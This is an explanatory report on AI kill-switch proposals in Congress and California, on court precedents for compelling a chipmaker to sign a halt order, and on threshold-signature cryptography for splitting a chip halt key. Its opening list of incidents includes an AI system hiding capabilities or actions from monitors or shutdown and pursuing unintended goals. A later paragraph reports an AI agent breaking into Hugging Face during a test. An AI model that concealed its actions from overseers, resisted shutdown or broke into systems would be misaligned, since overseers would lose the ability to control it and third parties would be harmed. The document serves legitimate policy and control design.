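- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

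The bill requires that an incident "has occurred", but only the second kind of incident requires any harm. A model hiding its plans from a monitor would count even if it had not yet hurt anyone, and the fourth kind is broad enough to include fairly trivial misbehaviour. The secretary could not act on a prediction alone. If tests suggested that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, that result would not be an incident, because the bill excludes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) and other structured testing.

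The exclusion may even leave out the event that made the bill urgent. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. One could reasonably argue that the bill would still cover the break-in, because it happened to a real company outside the test and the definition of a covered system does not itself require a public release. Congress would do better to settle this in the bill's text than to leave it to a judge during the next incident.

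**What the secretary could order.** The secretary could order a company to stop the model from answering, end all access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to take these steps before any order was issued. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or switching users to an older version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

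After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records. It would also have to warn affected users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this. The bill sets no deadline in hours for the shutdown and no date on which an order expires. Unlike Sobel's British amendment, it would not create a secure channel for orders.

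Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours after receiving a halt order to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would not suspend the order. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it. The bill does not clearly require the company to wait for the secretary's answer before going to court.

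This arrangement suits an emergency, because a right to suspend the order would let any company delay a halt by objecting. But it also makes the first decision especially important, because a mistaken shutdown could last for days before anyone outside the department examined it. The secretary would also have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

A company that refused to comply would face a maximum penalty of $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its technology, so the higher penalty would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For the largest companies, the multiple would be smaller. Because the department must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining anyone, the penalty could deter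 refusal but could not itself stop a model in the first few hours. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order.

### Why the bill would not reach chipmakers

The bill would bind companies that operate AI systems and offer them to others. It would not cover a firm that only sells chips, however much money the firm makes from AI. Nvidia could meet the definition if it ran a large enough AI service of its own, but the order would apply to that service and not to the chips in other companies' data centres.

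The text does not require halt circuits, operating licences or signing keys. Its closest provision would require the department to consider letting companies reduce "compute allocation", among other things. The secretary could perhaps order a cloud company to use a key it held to its own accelerators. If the chipmaker held the key instead, the secretary would need a different law, or a court willing to use the All Writs Act, which lets federal judges issue orders in support of their jurisdiction.

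The secretary could not order the imaginary firm in the Brown white paper to do anything if it earned less than $500 million from the model. The original developer might be large enough to be bound by an order, but it could not carry one out because it would have no control over the adapted copy.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create a similar gap. Congressman Ted Lieu has acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect them, because their developers cannot fix them once they are on the internet. The best argument for putting a halt circuit in the chip is that it would not depend on the developer's cooperation. Whoever ordered the halt would still need a way to tell which chips were running the dangerous copy, or permission to stop them all.

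In late November 2026 the bill was still before the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. His election as chair of the House Democratic caucus improves its prospects if he has to reintroduce it, since Broadband Breakfast reports that Democrats will control the next House.

### Rival bills in Congress

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would stop, and when it would be justified. The proposals in Congress disagree about who would trigger it.

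The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave the decision to companies. It would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by its developer. The bill appears to be S. 5417, one of the proposals Feldgoise and colleagues refer to. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that such an open-ended rule would affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the subject. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

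Eight days later Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name. It too would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to Targeted News Service's *Kean Introduces AI Kill Switch Legislation* (2026).

A switch that only the developer can use doesn't help if the developer refuses to use it. It could still be useful if officials found authority elsewhere to order a halt, because the company would be technically able to comply. But the switch is a poor substitute for the power to order a halt, and judging by their sponsors' descriptions, neither bill should count as granting that power.

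A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a release is easier than stopping a model already in use, because the model has not yet spread to customers. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in mid-September senators did not expect Kennedy's bill or rival proposals from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley to move soon. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

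### California's plan

California has gone further than Congress in one respect, because Governor Gavin Newsom has asked for a government power to shut down AI systems. He issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to advance the creation of a kill switch, and appointed four outside experts to advise on it. They included Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies AI regulation, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

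The resulting recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. They would let state officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

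The shorter reporting period is an advantage over Lieu's bill, which also allows 15 days. An official cannot order a timely halt if the company may wait two weeks to report the incident. Demonstrations would also help, because a company might discover during one that its shutdown procedure did not work. But waiting for a company to refuse could waste time if the state first had to establish the refusal.

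| Proposal | Who could order a halt | What companies would have to do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H.R. 9917 (Lieu and Moran)** | The secretary of homeland security | Keep the ability to stop a model, and report incidents within 15 days | In a House committee |
| **S. 5417 (apparently Kennedy's bill)** | No government official; the developer controls the switch | Build a kill switch into advanced models | Blocked from fast passage in September |
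| **Kean's House bill** | No government power in its sponsor's opening description | Install an emergency kill switch | Introduced in September, not law |
| **California's recommendations** | State officials, if the company refuses to act | Demonstrate a shutdown, and report critical incidents within 48 hours | Awaiting legislation |

The recommendations are not legally binding. California's legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". A proposed ballot initiative would create a commission that could issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm", according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. That trigger is better suited to prevention than one that requires an incident to happen first.

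Congress could still override whatever California passes. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found that no new bill text had followed.

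Many leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, as does Nvidia, so the state could, unusually, try to regulate the company that makes the chips as well as those that run models on them. Its recommended shutdown power is aimed at the developers.

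## Compelling a chipmaker to sign: the Apple–FBI dispute and later cases

If a chipmaker held the halt key and refused to use it, the government would have to ask a court to compel the company. The closest American precedent is a 2016 dispute in which the FBI tried to make Apple write and sign software to help agents get into an attacker's iPhone. No appeals court ruled on the dispute, but the filings contain most of the arguments a chipmaker would raise.

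### What the FBI wanted Apple to sign

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI got a warrant to search Farook's work iPhone, and the county that owned the phone consented. But agents did not know the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

On 16 February 2016 prosecutors asked for Apple's help under the All Writs Act. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the US District Court for the Central District of California signed the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* the same day. It required Apple to disable the erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove any delay that the software added between guesses. The order suggested that Apple supply a signed software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory. The file would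 contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would work on no other phone. Apple had five business days to object. Apple (2016) complained in a letter to a New York judge that it had asked to be heard before any such application but had not had the chance.

An iPhone checks for Apple's signature before it runs an operating system, so the FBI could not have solved the problem by writing the software itself. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) quotes Apple's security guide, which says that "only Apple-signed code can be installed on a device". The signature also covers the phone's identifier, so changing the identifier would invalidate the signature.

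### The All Writs Act and the three-part test

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" if the orders are consistent with "the usages and principles of law". A judge can therefore use it only to support a power the court already has, which in this case was the power to have its search warrant carried out.

*United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977) is the leading case on using the All Writs Act against a company that has done nothing wrong. The FBI was investigating illegal gambling and wanted the phone company's help with pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to help. Courts have since drawn three questions from the decision: how far removed the company is from the matter, how heavy a burden the order imposes, and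 whether the company's help is necessary.

On the first question, the US Department of Justice argued that Apple remained close to every iPhone it sold because it alone decided, by signing software, what each one could run. Apple (2016) answered in its brief of 15 March that it neither owned nor possessed the phone at issue, and that the crime had ended months earlier. The phone company's lines had been used in a continuing crime.

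The second question took up most of the argument. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to make the software. Prosecutors pointed out that Apple had 100,000 employees, and offered to pay its reasonable costs. They relied on *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring a phone company to program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple answered that this "programming" had meant a technician typing commands into a system the company already used for tracing. In a similar case from 1979, it had taken less than a minute. Apple, however, would have to design and test an operating system that it considered too dangerous to create.

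Apple worried more about its other customers than about the labour. Prosecutors had argued that the software could not endanger other phones, because any altered version would need a fresh signature from Apple. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, answered that once the software existed, Apple or an intruder with enough access could adapt it to another phone of the same model within minutes. The need for a fresh signature protects well against a stolen file, but not against repeated court orders. James Comey, then director of the FBI, had told Congress that he would "of course" go back to the courts in later cases.

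Apple said the FBI had not shown that the order was necessary, because it had not shown that other agencies were unable to open the phone. Prosecutors said they did not have to consult the whole federal government first, since the All Writs Act covers orders that are "necessary or appropriate".

### Whether a signature is speech

Apple also invoked the First Amendment. Courts had treated computer code as speech, and Apple argued that the order would make the company express a view it opposed. Apple objected separately to signing the code, which it said would amount to endorsing something it thought dangerous. EFF, a digital-rights group, made the same point about signatures in a brief for 46 technologists.

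Prosecutors said this was conduct with an incidental effect on speech, and noted that nobody outside Apple would see the code. They compared it to a 2006 case in which the Supreme Court rejected law schools' objections to hosting military recruiters. Hosting the recruiters did not imply that the schools agreed with them, and prosecutors argued that the public would likewise understand that Apple was acting under a court order.

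### Demanding the key instead

In a footnote to their brief, prosecutors wrote that they had not asked for Apple's source code and private signing key because they thought Apple would find that "less palatable". They added that if Apple preferred, handing them over might save its programmers some work. In the same brief, they described the source code and the signature as "the keys to the kingdom". Apple treated the suggestion as a threat and called the security implications "catastrophic".

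The footnote cited the case of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. In 2013 the FBI obtained an order to collect data about the messages of one user, later identified as Edward Snowden. Lavabit encrypted its connections, so the court ordered it to hand over the private key that protected them for all its customers, about 400,000 in total. Ladar Levison, the owner, first supplied the key as 11 pages of print almost too small to read. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He produced one after two days and closed the service the next day.

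A federal appeals court upheld the penalties in April 2014, mainly because Lavabit had not properly raised its objections in the lower court. The appeals court did not decide whether the government had been entitled to the key. The case is good evidence that a judge might order a company to surrender a key and penalize it for not complying, but it is weak authority for the claim that such an order is lawful. It also rested on surveillance laws that don't obviously apply to halting chips.

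### Two cases without an appellate ruling

On 29 February 2016, in a separate case about a drug suspect's iPhone, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in New York held that the All Writs Act did not authorise the order prosecutors wanted (*In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, 2016). *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), a summary by ZwillGen, a law firm that represented Apple, reports that he considered whether the act settled if the government could compel Apple to help, not whether the government ought to have that power.

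Orenstein's main reason was that Congress had already legislated on the subject. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone carriers to build in the ability to carry out wiretaps but imposes no similar duty on Apple. As Techdirt's *Judge In Different Apple Case* (2016) explains, he concluded that prosecutors could not use the All Writs Act to obtain what Congress had declined to give them. In the California case, prosecutors argued that Congress's silence left the courts' power intact.

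The government appealed against Orenstein's ruling on 7 March. It dropped the case in April after someone supplied the passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc* (2016).

The California case had already ended in much the same way. The day before a hearing on 22 March, prosecutors asked for a delay because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. On 28 March, 41 days after the order, they told the court that the method had worked and they no longer needed Apple. The FBI's claim that only Apple could help was wrong. Neither judge's decision binds other courts, so a chipmaker and the government could each cite one of them.

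### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain has a law aimed more directly at this problem, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It allows the home secretary to give a company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most of a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices, where Apple cannot use them. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025 and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

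In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand on Apple. By October the *Financial Times* was reporting a new order. It was believed to cover only British users, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

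On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even admitting this would damage national security. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), kept the content of the notice secret and have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it already had.

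A similar notice to a chipmaker could require it to keep a halt key ready, which would avoid a dispute over new software during an emergency. But a company may withdraw a product instead of weakening it, as Apple did. Secrecy would be particularly harmful because Nvidia could hardly convince a foreign buyer that its chips had no hidden controls if the law forbade it to discuss government notices.

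### How the arguments would apply to a halt order

A chipmaker would first argue that the All Writs Act cannot create a power to halt chips. The San Bernardino order helped carry out a warrant, and a halt order would need to support something similar. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law and a court was enforcing a shutdown order against a cloud company, the judge might order the chipmaker to help. Even then, the chipmaker could adopt Orenstein's reasoning and argue that Congress had chosen to regulate companies that operate AI systems but not chipmakers.

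Apple's complaint about the work would be much weaker if the chips already had a halt circuit and the chipmaker had prepared the message, because signing it would take minutes and require no new code. That is closer to the phone technician's one-minute task than to writing a new operating system. The complaint would apply in full if the chipmaker first had to write firmware to make existing accelerators stop, though the order might be useless anyway because the programming would take weeks.

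A court could still refuse to compel a company even if the task were easy. Orenstein refused to make Apple extract data from the New York iPhone, although Apple could already do so on the phone's older operating system and had done it for years under earlier court orders.

The free-speech argument is also much weaker here, because the chipmaker would be compelled only to sign. A chipmaker could still argue that signing an order to halt endorses the halt. The designers could weaken this claim by publishing a rule that a signature means only that the keyholder has received a lawful order.

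The chipmaker would find it harder than Apple did to claim that it was far removed from the matter. The emergency would be under way on its chips, much as the gamblers were using the phone company's lines, and the chipmaker would have kept a key for this purpose. It could fairly reply that it did not know what its customers were running, but the Supreme Court did not require the phone company to know about the gambling.

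A chipmaker would have a stronger case than Apple on harm to customers who have done nothing wrong. Prosecutors could dismiss Apple's fears about other iPhone users as speculation, but a broad halt would certainly and immediately stop other people's work. As an illustration, if 100,000 accelerators rented for $3 an hour each, a one-day halt would cost $7.2 million in rent, not counting the customers' losses. The government could offer to pay the chipmaker for signing, as it offered to pay Apple, but this would not compensate the customers.

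*Plum Creek*, a 1979 appeals court decision that Apple cited, might help the chipmaker resist an order to sign. The court refused to make a timber company let its workers wear monitoring equipment for a safety inspection, partly because the devices could catch in the sawmill's machinery. Prosecutors distinguished the case by arguing that nobody at Apple would be in physical danger. They could not make that argument about patients in a hospital that relied on the halted chips. The government would have a far better reason for its request than the inspectors did, but it would still be wise to ask for a narrow order. The San Bernardino order named one phone, and a halt order could name particular chips if officials knew which ones to stop.

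Whether officials needed the chipmaker's help would depend on what other ways they had to stop the chips. If they knew which building held the chips and its operator was willing to cut the power, the chipmaker could reasonably say its signature was unnecessary. If the chips were scattered or hidden, or the operator refused, the signature might be the only quick option. The FBI's experience might make a judge more sceptical of an official who said there was no other way.

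The threat to take the key would be more practical against a chipmaker than it was against Apple. The government would have needed Apple's source code as well as its key, and Apple doubted that outsiders could use the code effectively. A halt message is short and needs no source code, so the key might be enough. A key that could sign only halt orders would let officials stop chips but not install software on them, while the chipmaker's general firmware key would let them do both. With either key, officials could sign later halts without returning to court, and if the matching public key was fused into the chips, the chipmaker could not switch those chips to a new key.

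Under halt by lapse, a judge would only have to forbid the chipmaker to renew the licences, not compel it to sign anything. This avoids most of the argument about forced labour, though it would harm customers just as much.

Delay is a problem with every way of compelling a signature. Pym signed her order within a day, but Apple had still not complied 41 days later, and even the daily fines against Lavabit took two days to work. If an emergency lasted only hours, a chipmaker determined to resist could probably hold out until it was over.

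### When the company holds only one share of the key

Compelling the chipmaker may not be enough if several keyholders must sign together. Suppose any three of five keyholders can produce a valid signature, and two of the five are American companies. An American court could order both to sign, but the government would still need a third keyholder abroad, whose own country's law might forbid it from helping.

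Each company would have a new argument that its signature isn't necessary, because three other keyholders could always sign without it. A judge might respond by ordering both American companies to sign and treating their key shares as a set. The free-speech claim would almost disappear, because a threshold signature looks the same whichever keyholders made it, so nobody could read it as one company's endorsement.

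An order to surrender the key would also achieve less, because officials could not sign anything with one share, or even with both American shares. If at least three of the five keyholders were in the United States, a court could order them to hand over their shares, and the government would then hold the equivalent of the whole key. To stop renewals under halt by lapse, a court would also have to forbid three of the five to sign, because any three who remained free could keep the chips running.

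## Splitting the signing key among several parties

The simplest way to make a halt depend on several parties is to give each one its own signing key, which is called multisignature. The chip stores all the public keys and stops only if enough keyholders have signed the order. Other methods divide a single signing key into shares, so the chip stores one public key and checks one signature. This saves space on the chip and makes it easier to change the keyholders, but the signature doesn't show which of them signed.

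### Counting separate signatures

Suppose a chip should stop when any three of five keyholders agree. The factory writes the five keyholders' public keys into the chip, and an order arrives with three signatures, each labelled with its keyholder's number. The chip checks each signature against the matching public key. It must also confirm that the three numbers differ, because otherwise one keyholder could supply all three signatures.

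Storing the extra keys takes very little space. A public key for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, is 32 bytes, so four extra keys add 1,024 bits. Read-only memory needs roughly one transistor per bit, so the keys would make each of Petrie's 40,000-transistor security blocks less than 3% larger. Most of the block is the signature-checking circuit, at about 9,000 logic gates, and that circuit can check three signatures one after another without being made larger. A designer short of space could store a 32-byte fingerprint of the whole list of keys and include the keys in each order.

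The burden is greater under halt by lapse. With Petrie's inputs, requiring three signatures on every operating licence would increase the number of signatures sent to the chips from two billion to six billion a day.

In return, anyone with a copy of the order can see which keyholders approved it, so a parliament investigating a needless halt would not have to rely on the keyholders' own account. The record is incomplete, though, because a missing signature doesn't prove that a keyholder refused. The list of keys is also fused into the chips and can't be changed, so they would go on accepting the signature of a keyholder that had since been dissolved or taken over.

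### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among *n* people so that any *t* of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on.

Let *d* be the signing key. A dealer picks random numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₜ₋₁ and forms the polynomial

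*f*(*x*) = *d* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₜ₋₁*x*ᵗ⁻¹,

with all arithmetic modulo a prime *p*. Keyholder number *i* receives the share *f*(*i*). The key is the constant term, *f*(0), which the dealer gives to nobody.

For example, suppose *p* = 13, the key is 7 and any two of three keyholders are enough. The polynomial is then a line. With a random coefficient of 5, it is *f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x*. Keyholder 1 receives *f*(1) = 12. Keyholder 2 receives *f*(2) = 17, which is 4 modulo 13, and keyholder 3 receives *f*(3) = 22, which is 9 modulo 13.

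If keyholders 1 and 3 combine their shares, they can calculate the line's slope as (9 − 12)/(3 − 1), or −3/2. Modulo 13, −3 is the same as 10, so the slope is 10/2, or 5. Going back from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives the key, 12 − 5 = 7. Without another share, keyholder 1 knows only that the key and the slope add up to 12. Every possible key from 0 to 12 fits some slope, so keyholder 1 can't rule any of them out.

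A general formula covers larger groups. Each participating keyholder *i* multiplies its share by a weight *λ*ᵢ, and the results add up to *d*. The weight is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over all the other participants *j*, so it depends only on who takes part. In the example, *λ*₁ = 3/2 = 8 and *λ*₃ = −1/2 = 6 modulo 13. The weighted shares add up to 8 × 12 + 6 × 9 = 150, which again leaves 7 when divided by 13.

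Shamir's method protects a key in storage but not in use. To sign a halt order, the keyholders must combine their shares on a machine, which then holds the whole key. Anyone who controls that machine can copy the key and sign alone from then on. The dealer, who splits the key into shares at the start, can also copy it.

### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature avoids this weakness because each keyholder uses its share to compute part of a signature, and only those parts are combined. The best-known scheme is FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced in 2020. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it in detail.

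FROST produces Schnorr signatures, the family to which Ed25519 belongs. As before, *G* is a fixed point on an agreed curve and *Q* = *dG* is the public key. A single signer with a message *m* picks a one-time random number *k* and computes

- *R* = *kG*,
- *c* = hash(*R*, *Q*, *m*), a number that depends on the message,
- *v* = *k* + *cd*.

The signature is the pair (*R*, *v*), and the chip accepts it if *vG* = *R* + *cQ*. Since *v* is the sum of a term involving *k* and a term involving *d*, several people can each compute a piece of it and add the pieces.

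**Creating the key.** The keyholders can do without a dealer through distributed key generation:

1. Each keyholder *j* picks its own random polynomial *f*ⱼ of degree *t* − 1. It publishes every coefficient multiplied by *G*, which commits it to the polynomial without revealing it.
2. It sends the number *f*ⱼ(*i*) privately to each other keyholder *i*.
3. Keyholder *i* checks each number it receives against the sender's published values, then adds them all up, including the one from its own polynomial. The total is its share, *d*ᵢ.

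The signing key *d* is the sum of all the constant terms, and nobody ever computes it. Everyone can compute *Q* by adding the published versions of those terms. In the small example, the three keyholders might pick 3 + *x*, 9 + 2*x* and 8 + 2*x*, which add up to 20 + 5*x*. Modulo 13, this is the same line as before, 7 + 5*x*. Komlo and Goldberg's protocol also requires each participant to prove that it knows its own constant term, so that nobody can choose a published value designed to cancel out the others.

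Connolly and colleagues' specification omits distributed key generation and describes only a trusted dealer, who must delete the key afterwards. A trusted dealer would be a poor choice for a fused key, since a dealer who secretly kept a copy could control the chips for as long as they lasted.

**Signing.** A coordinator passes messages between the keyholders but learns no secrets.

In round one, each participating keyholder *i* picks two one-time random numbers, *k*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, and sends the coordinator *K*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ*G* and *B*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ*G*.

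*Round two.* The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of these points. Each keyholder then computes

- *ρ*ᵢ = hash(*i*, *Q*, *m*, the list), called the binding factor, for itself and every other participant,
- *R*, the sum of *K*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*B*ᵢ over all the participants,
- *c* = hash(*R*, *Q*, *m*), exactly as a single signer would,
- *v*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*b*ᵢ + *cλ*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, its partial signature.

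The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get *v*. Because the weighted shares *λ*ᵢ*d*ᵢ add up to *d*, the total is *k* + *cd*, where *k* is the sum of everyone's one-time randomness.

To continue the example, let *c* = 4, and let the random parts *k*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*b*ᵢ be 5 for keyholder 1 and 10 for keyholder 3. Keyholder 1 sends 5 + 4 × 8 × 12 = 389, which is 12 modulo 13. Keyholder 3 sends 10 + 4 × 6 × 9 = 226, which is 5 modulo 13. The two numbers add up to 17, which is 4 modulo 13. A single signer with the whole key and *k* = 15 would get 15 + 4 × 7 = 43, which is also 4 modulo 13.

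The chip therefore receives one ordinary signature. With Ed25519, the signature is 64 bytes long however many keyholders sign, and an existing Ed25519 checker will accept it. Petrie's blocks check ECDSA signatures, so his design would need a different checking circuit to work with FROST.

The binding factor ties each partial signature to one message and one group of signers. Without it, an attacker who ran many signing sessions at once could combine their partial signatures into a valid signature on a message nobody had approved.

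A keyholder must also never use the same pair of one-time numbers twice, because other participants could use a repeated pair to work out that keyholder's share. Round one does not depend on the message, so keyholders could prepare their pairs in advance and answer an emergency with a single reply each. Connolly and colleagues leave this variant out of their specification. But if pairs were stored in advance, a keyholder who restored a signing device from an old backup might bring back a used pair without noticing.

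Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they are signing. Before sending a partial signature on a halt order, a signer would read which chips the order covers and how long the halt lasts, because FROST will sign any message the quorum accepts.

### Identifying a bad signer

One wrong partial signature makes the whole result invalid. The coordinator can find the culprit, because everyone knows each keyholder's individual public key, *Q*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ*G*. An honest partial signature satisfies

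*v*ᵢ*G* = *K*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ*B*ᵢ + *cλ*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ.

The coordinator can save time by testing the combined signature first and checking each party's part only if that test fails. The coordinator then drops the party that sent the bad part and starts again with another party.

Identifying a saboteur matters more in an emergency than in ordinary use. Five keyholders can form ten different groups of three, and a single saboteur belongs to six of them. A coordinator who could not identify the saboteur might waste several attempts. FaFROST, a variant of FROST, runs an extra identification step only when signing fails. Its team described the ability to identify bad signers as critical for deployment, according to *TCPT2* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme for its July event on threshold cryptography. The team also designed FaFROST to withstand an attacker who chooses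 which keyholders to corrupt during signing. Resistance to such an attacker is difficult to prove for FROST under standard assumptions.

The equation does not help with a keyholder who doesn't reply, so the coordinator needs a time limit. A 2022 add-on called ROAST solves both problems by starting new sessions with whoever has already replied, and it succeeds as long as *t* honest keyholders keep answering. The coordinator can still block a signature by refusing to pass on messages. Connolly and colleagues describe a version without a coordinator, in which participants send all messages to one another.

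Even when the coordinator knows which keyholders signed, that information is not available to the chip or the public. The keyholders could agree to publish separate signed approvals, but the chip would not enforce this, and a quorum that wanted to act secretly could withhold them.

### Refreshing the shares

An attacker might steal one share of the key this year and another two years later. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires each team submitting a scheme to discuss this kind of gradual attack, but does not require the scheme to include a defence against it.

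The usual defence is to replace the shares while keeping the key. The keyholders jointly generate a new random polynomial whose constant term is zero, and each adds its value of that polynomial to its old share. The constant term of the combined polynomial is still *d*, so the public key stays the same and the chips don't need to be changed.

In the example, adding 4*x* turns the line 7 + 5*x* into 7 + 9*x*. The shares change from 12, 4 and 9 to 3, 12 and 8. A thief who combined keyholder 1's old share with keyholder 3's new one would get 8 × 12 + 6 × 8 = 144, or 1 modulo 13, which is not the key.

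Refreshing the shares works only if the keyholders destroy their old ones and a thief has not already collected *t* shares from the same period. A keyholder who misses a refresh has a share that no longer works with the others. A related procedure can pass shares to new keyholders, which would let the membership change while the fused key stays the same.

### Which signatures are easy to split

Schnorr signatures are easy to split because they only add secrets together. Standard Ed25519 needs one adjustment. A single signer normally derives the one-time number *k* by hashing the message with a secret, but doing this in FROST could expose the key, so each keyholder uses fresh random numbers instead. The chip verifies the resulting signature the same way it would verify a single signer's.

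BLS signatures (named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham) are even easier to produce with a split key. The signature is *d* times a point that depends on the message, so each keyholder multiplies that point by its share, and the coordinator adds the results using the weights *λ*ᵢ. This takes one round and no one-time numbers. However, to check a BLS signature, the chip must perform a more complicated operation called a pairing. NIST also hasn't standardised BLS.

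An RSA signature raises the message to the power *d* modulo a large number *N*. Keyholders can each raise the message to a power based on their share and multiply the results together, again in one round. Creating the key is harder, because *N* is the product of two primes that no single keyholder may know. A typical 3,072-bit RSA public key also takes up 384 bytes, twelve times as much as an Ed25519 public key.

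ECDSA signing is awkward to split because its formula, *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*, divides by one secret and multiplies the result by another. If two keyholders each have part of 1/*k* and part of *d*, the product includes terms that combine one keyholder's part with the other's, and neither can compute those alone. Protocols for computing them jointly need more complex cryptography. Trout++ and Twig, which teams presented to NIST in July, reduce signing to two rounds. A third protocol, KU, prepares most of each signature in advance, which takes 1.3 milliseconds on average, but it assumes that most of the participants are honest. It would suit operating licences, which a signer has to issue in huge numbers.

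### Splitting post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate *d* from *Q* for every scheme described so far. Splitting the key would then be useless, since an attacker could read *Q* from any chip and would not need any keyholder's help. By 2035, NIST plans to stop allowing its quantum-vulnerable signature standards to be used alone, though it may still allow them in combination with a post-quantum scheme. Petrie wants at least some of the security blocks in each chip to resist quantum attacks.

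The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. It resembles a Schnorr signature but relies on a different mathematical problem. A candidate ML-DSA signature could reveal something about the key, so the signer tests each one and discards any that fail. Brandão and Peralta note that a signer needs about four or five attempts on average. Keyholders who share a key have to run these tests together without revealing information about the key.

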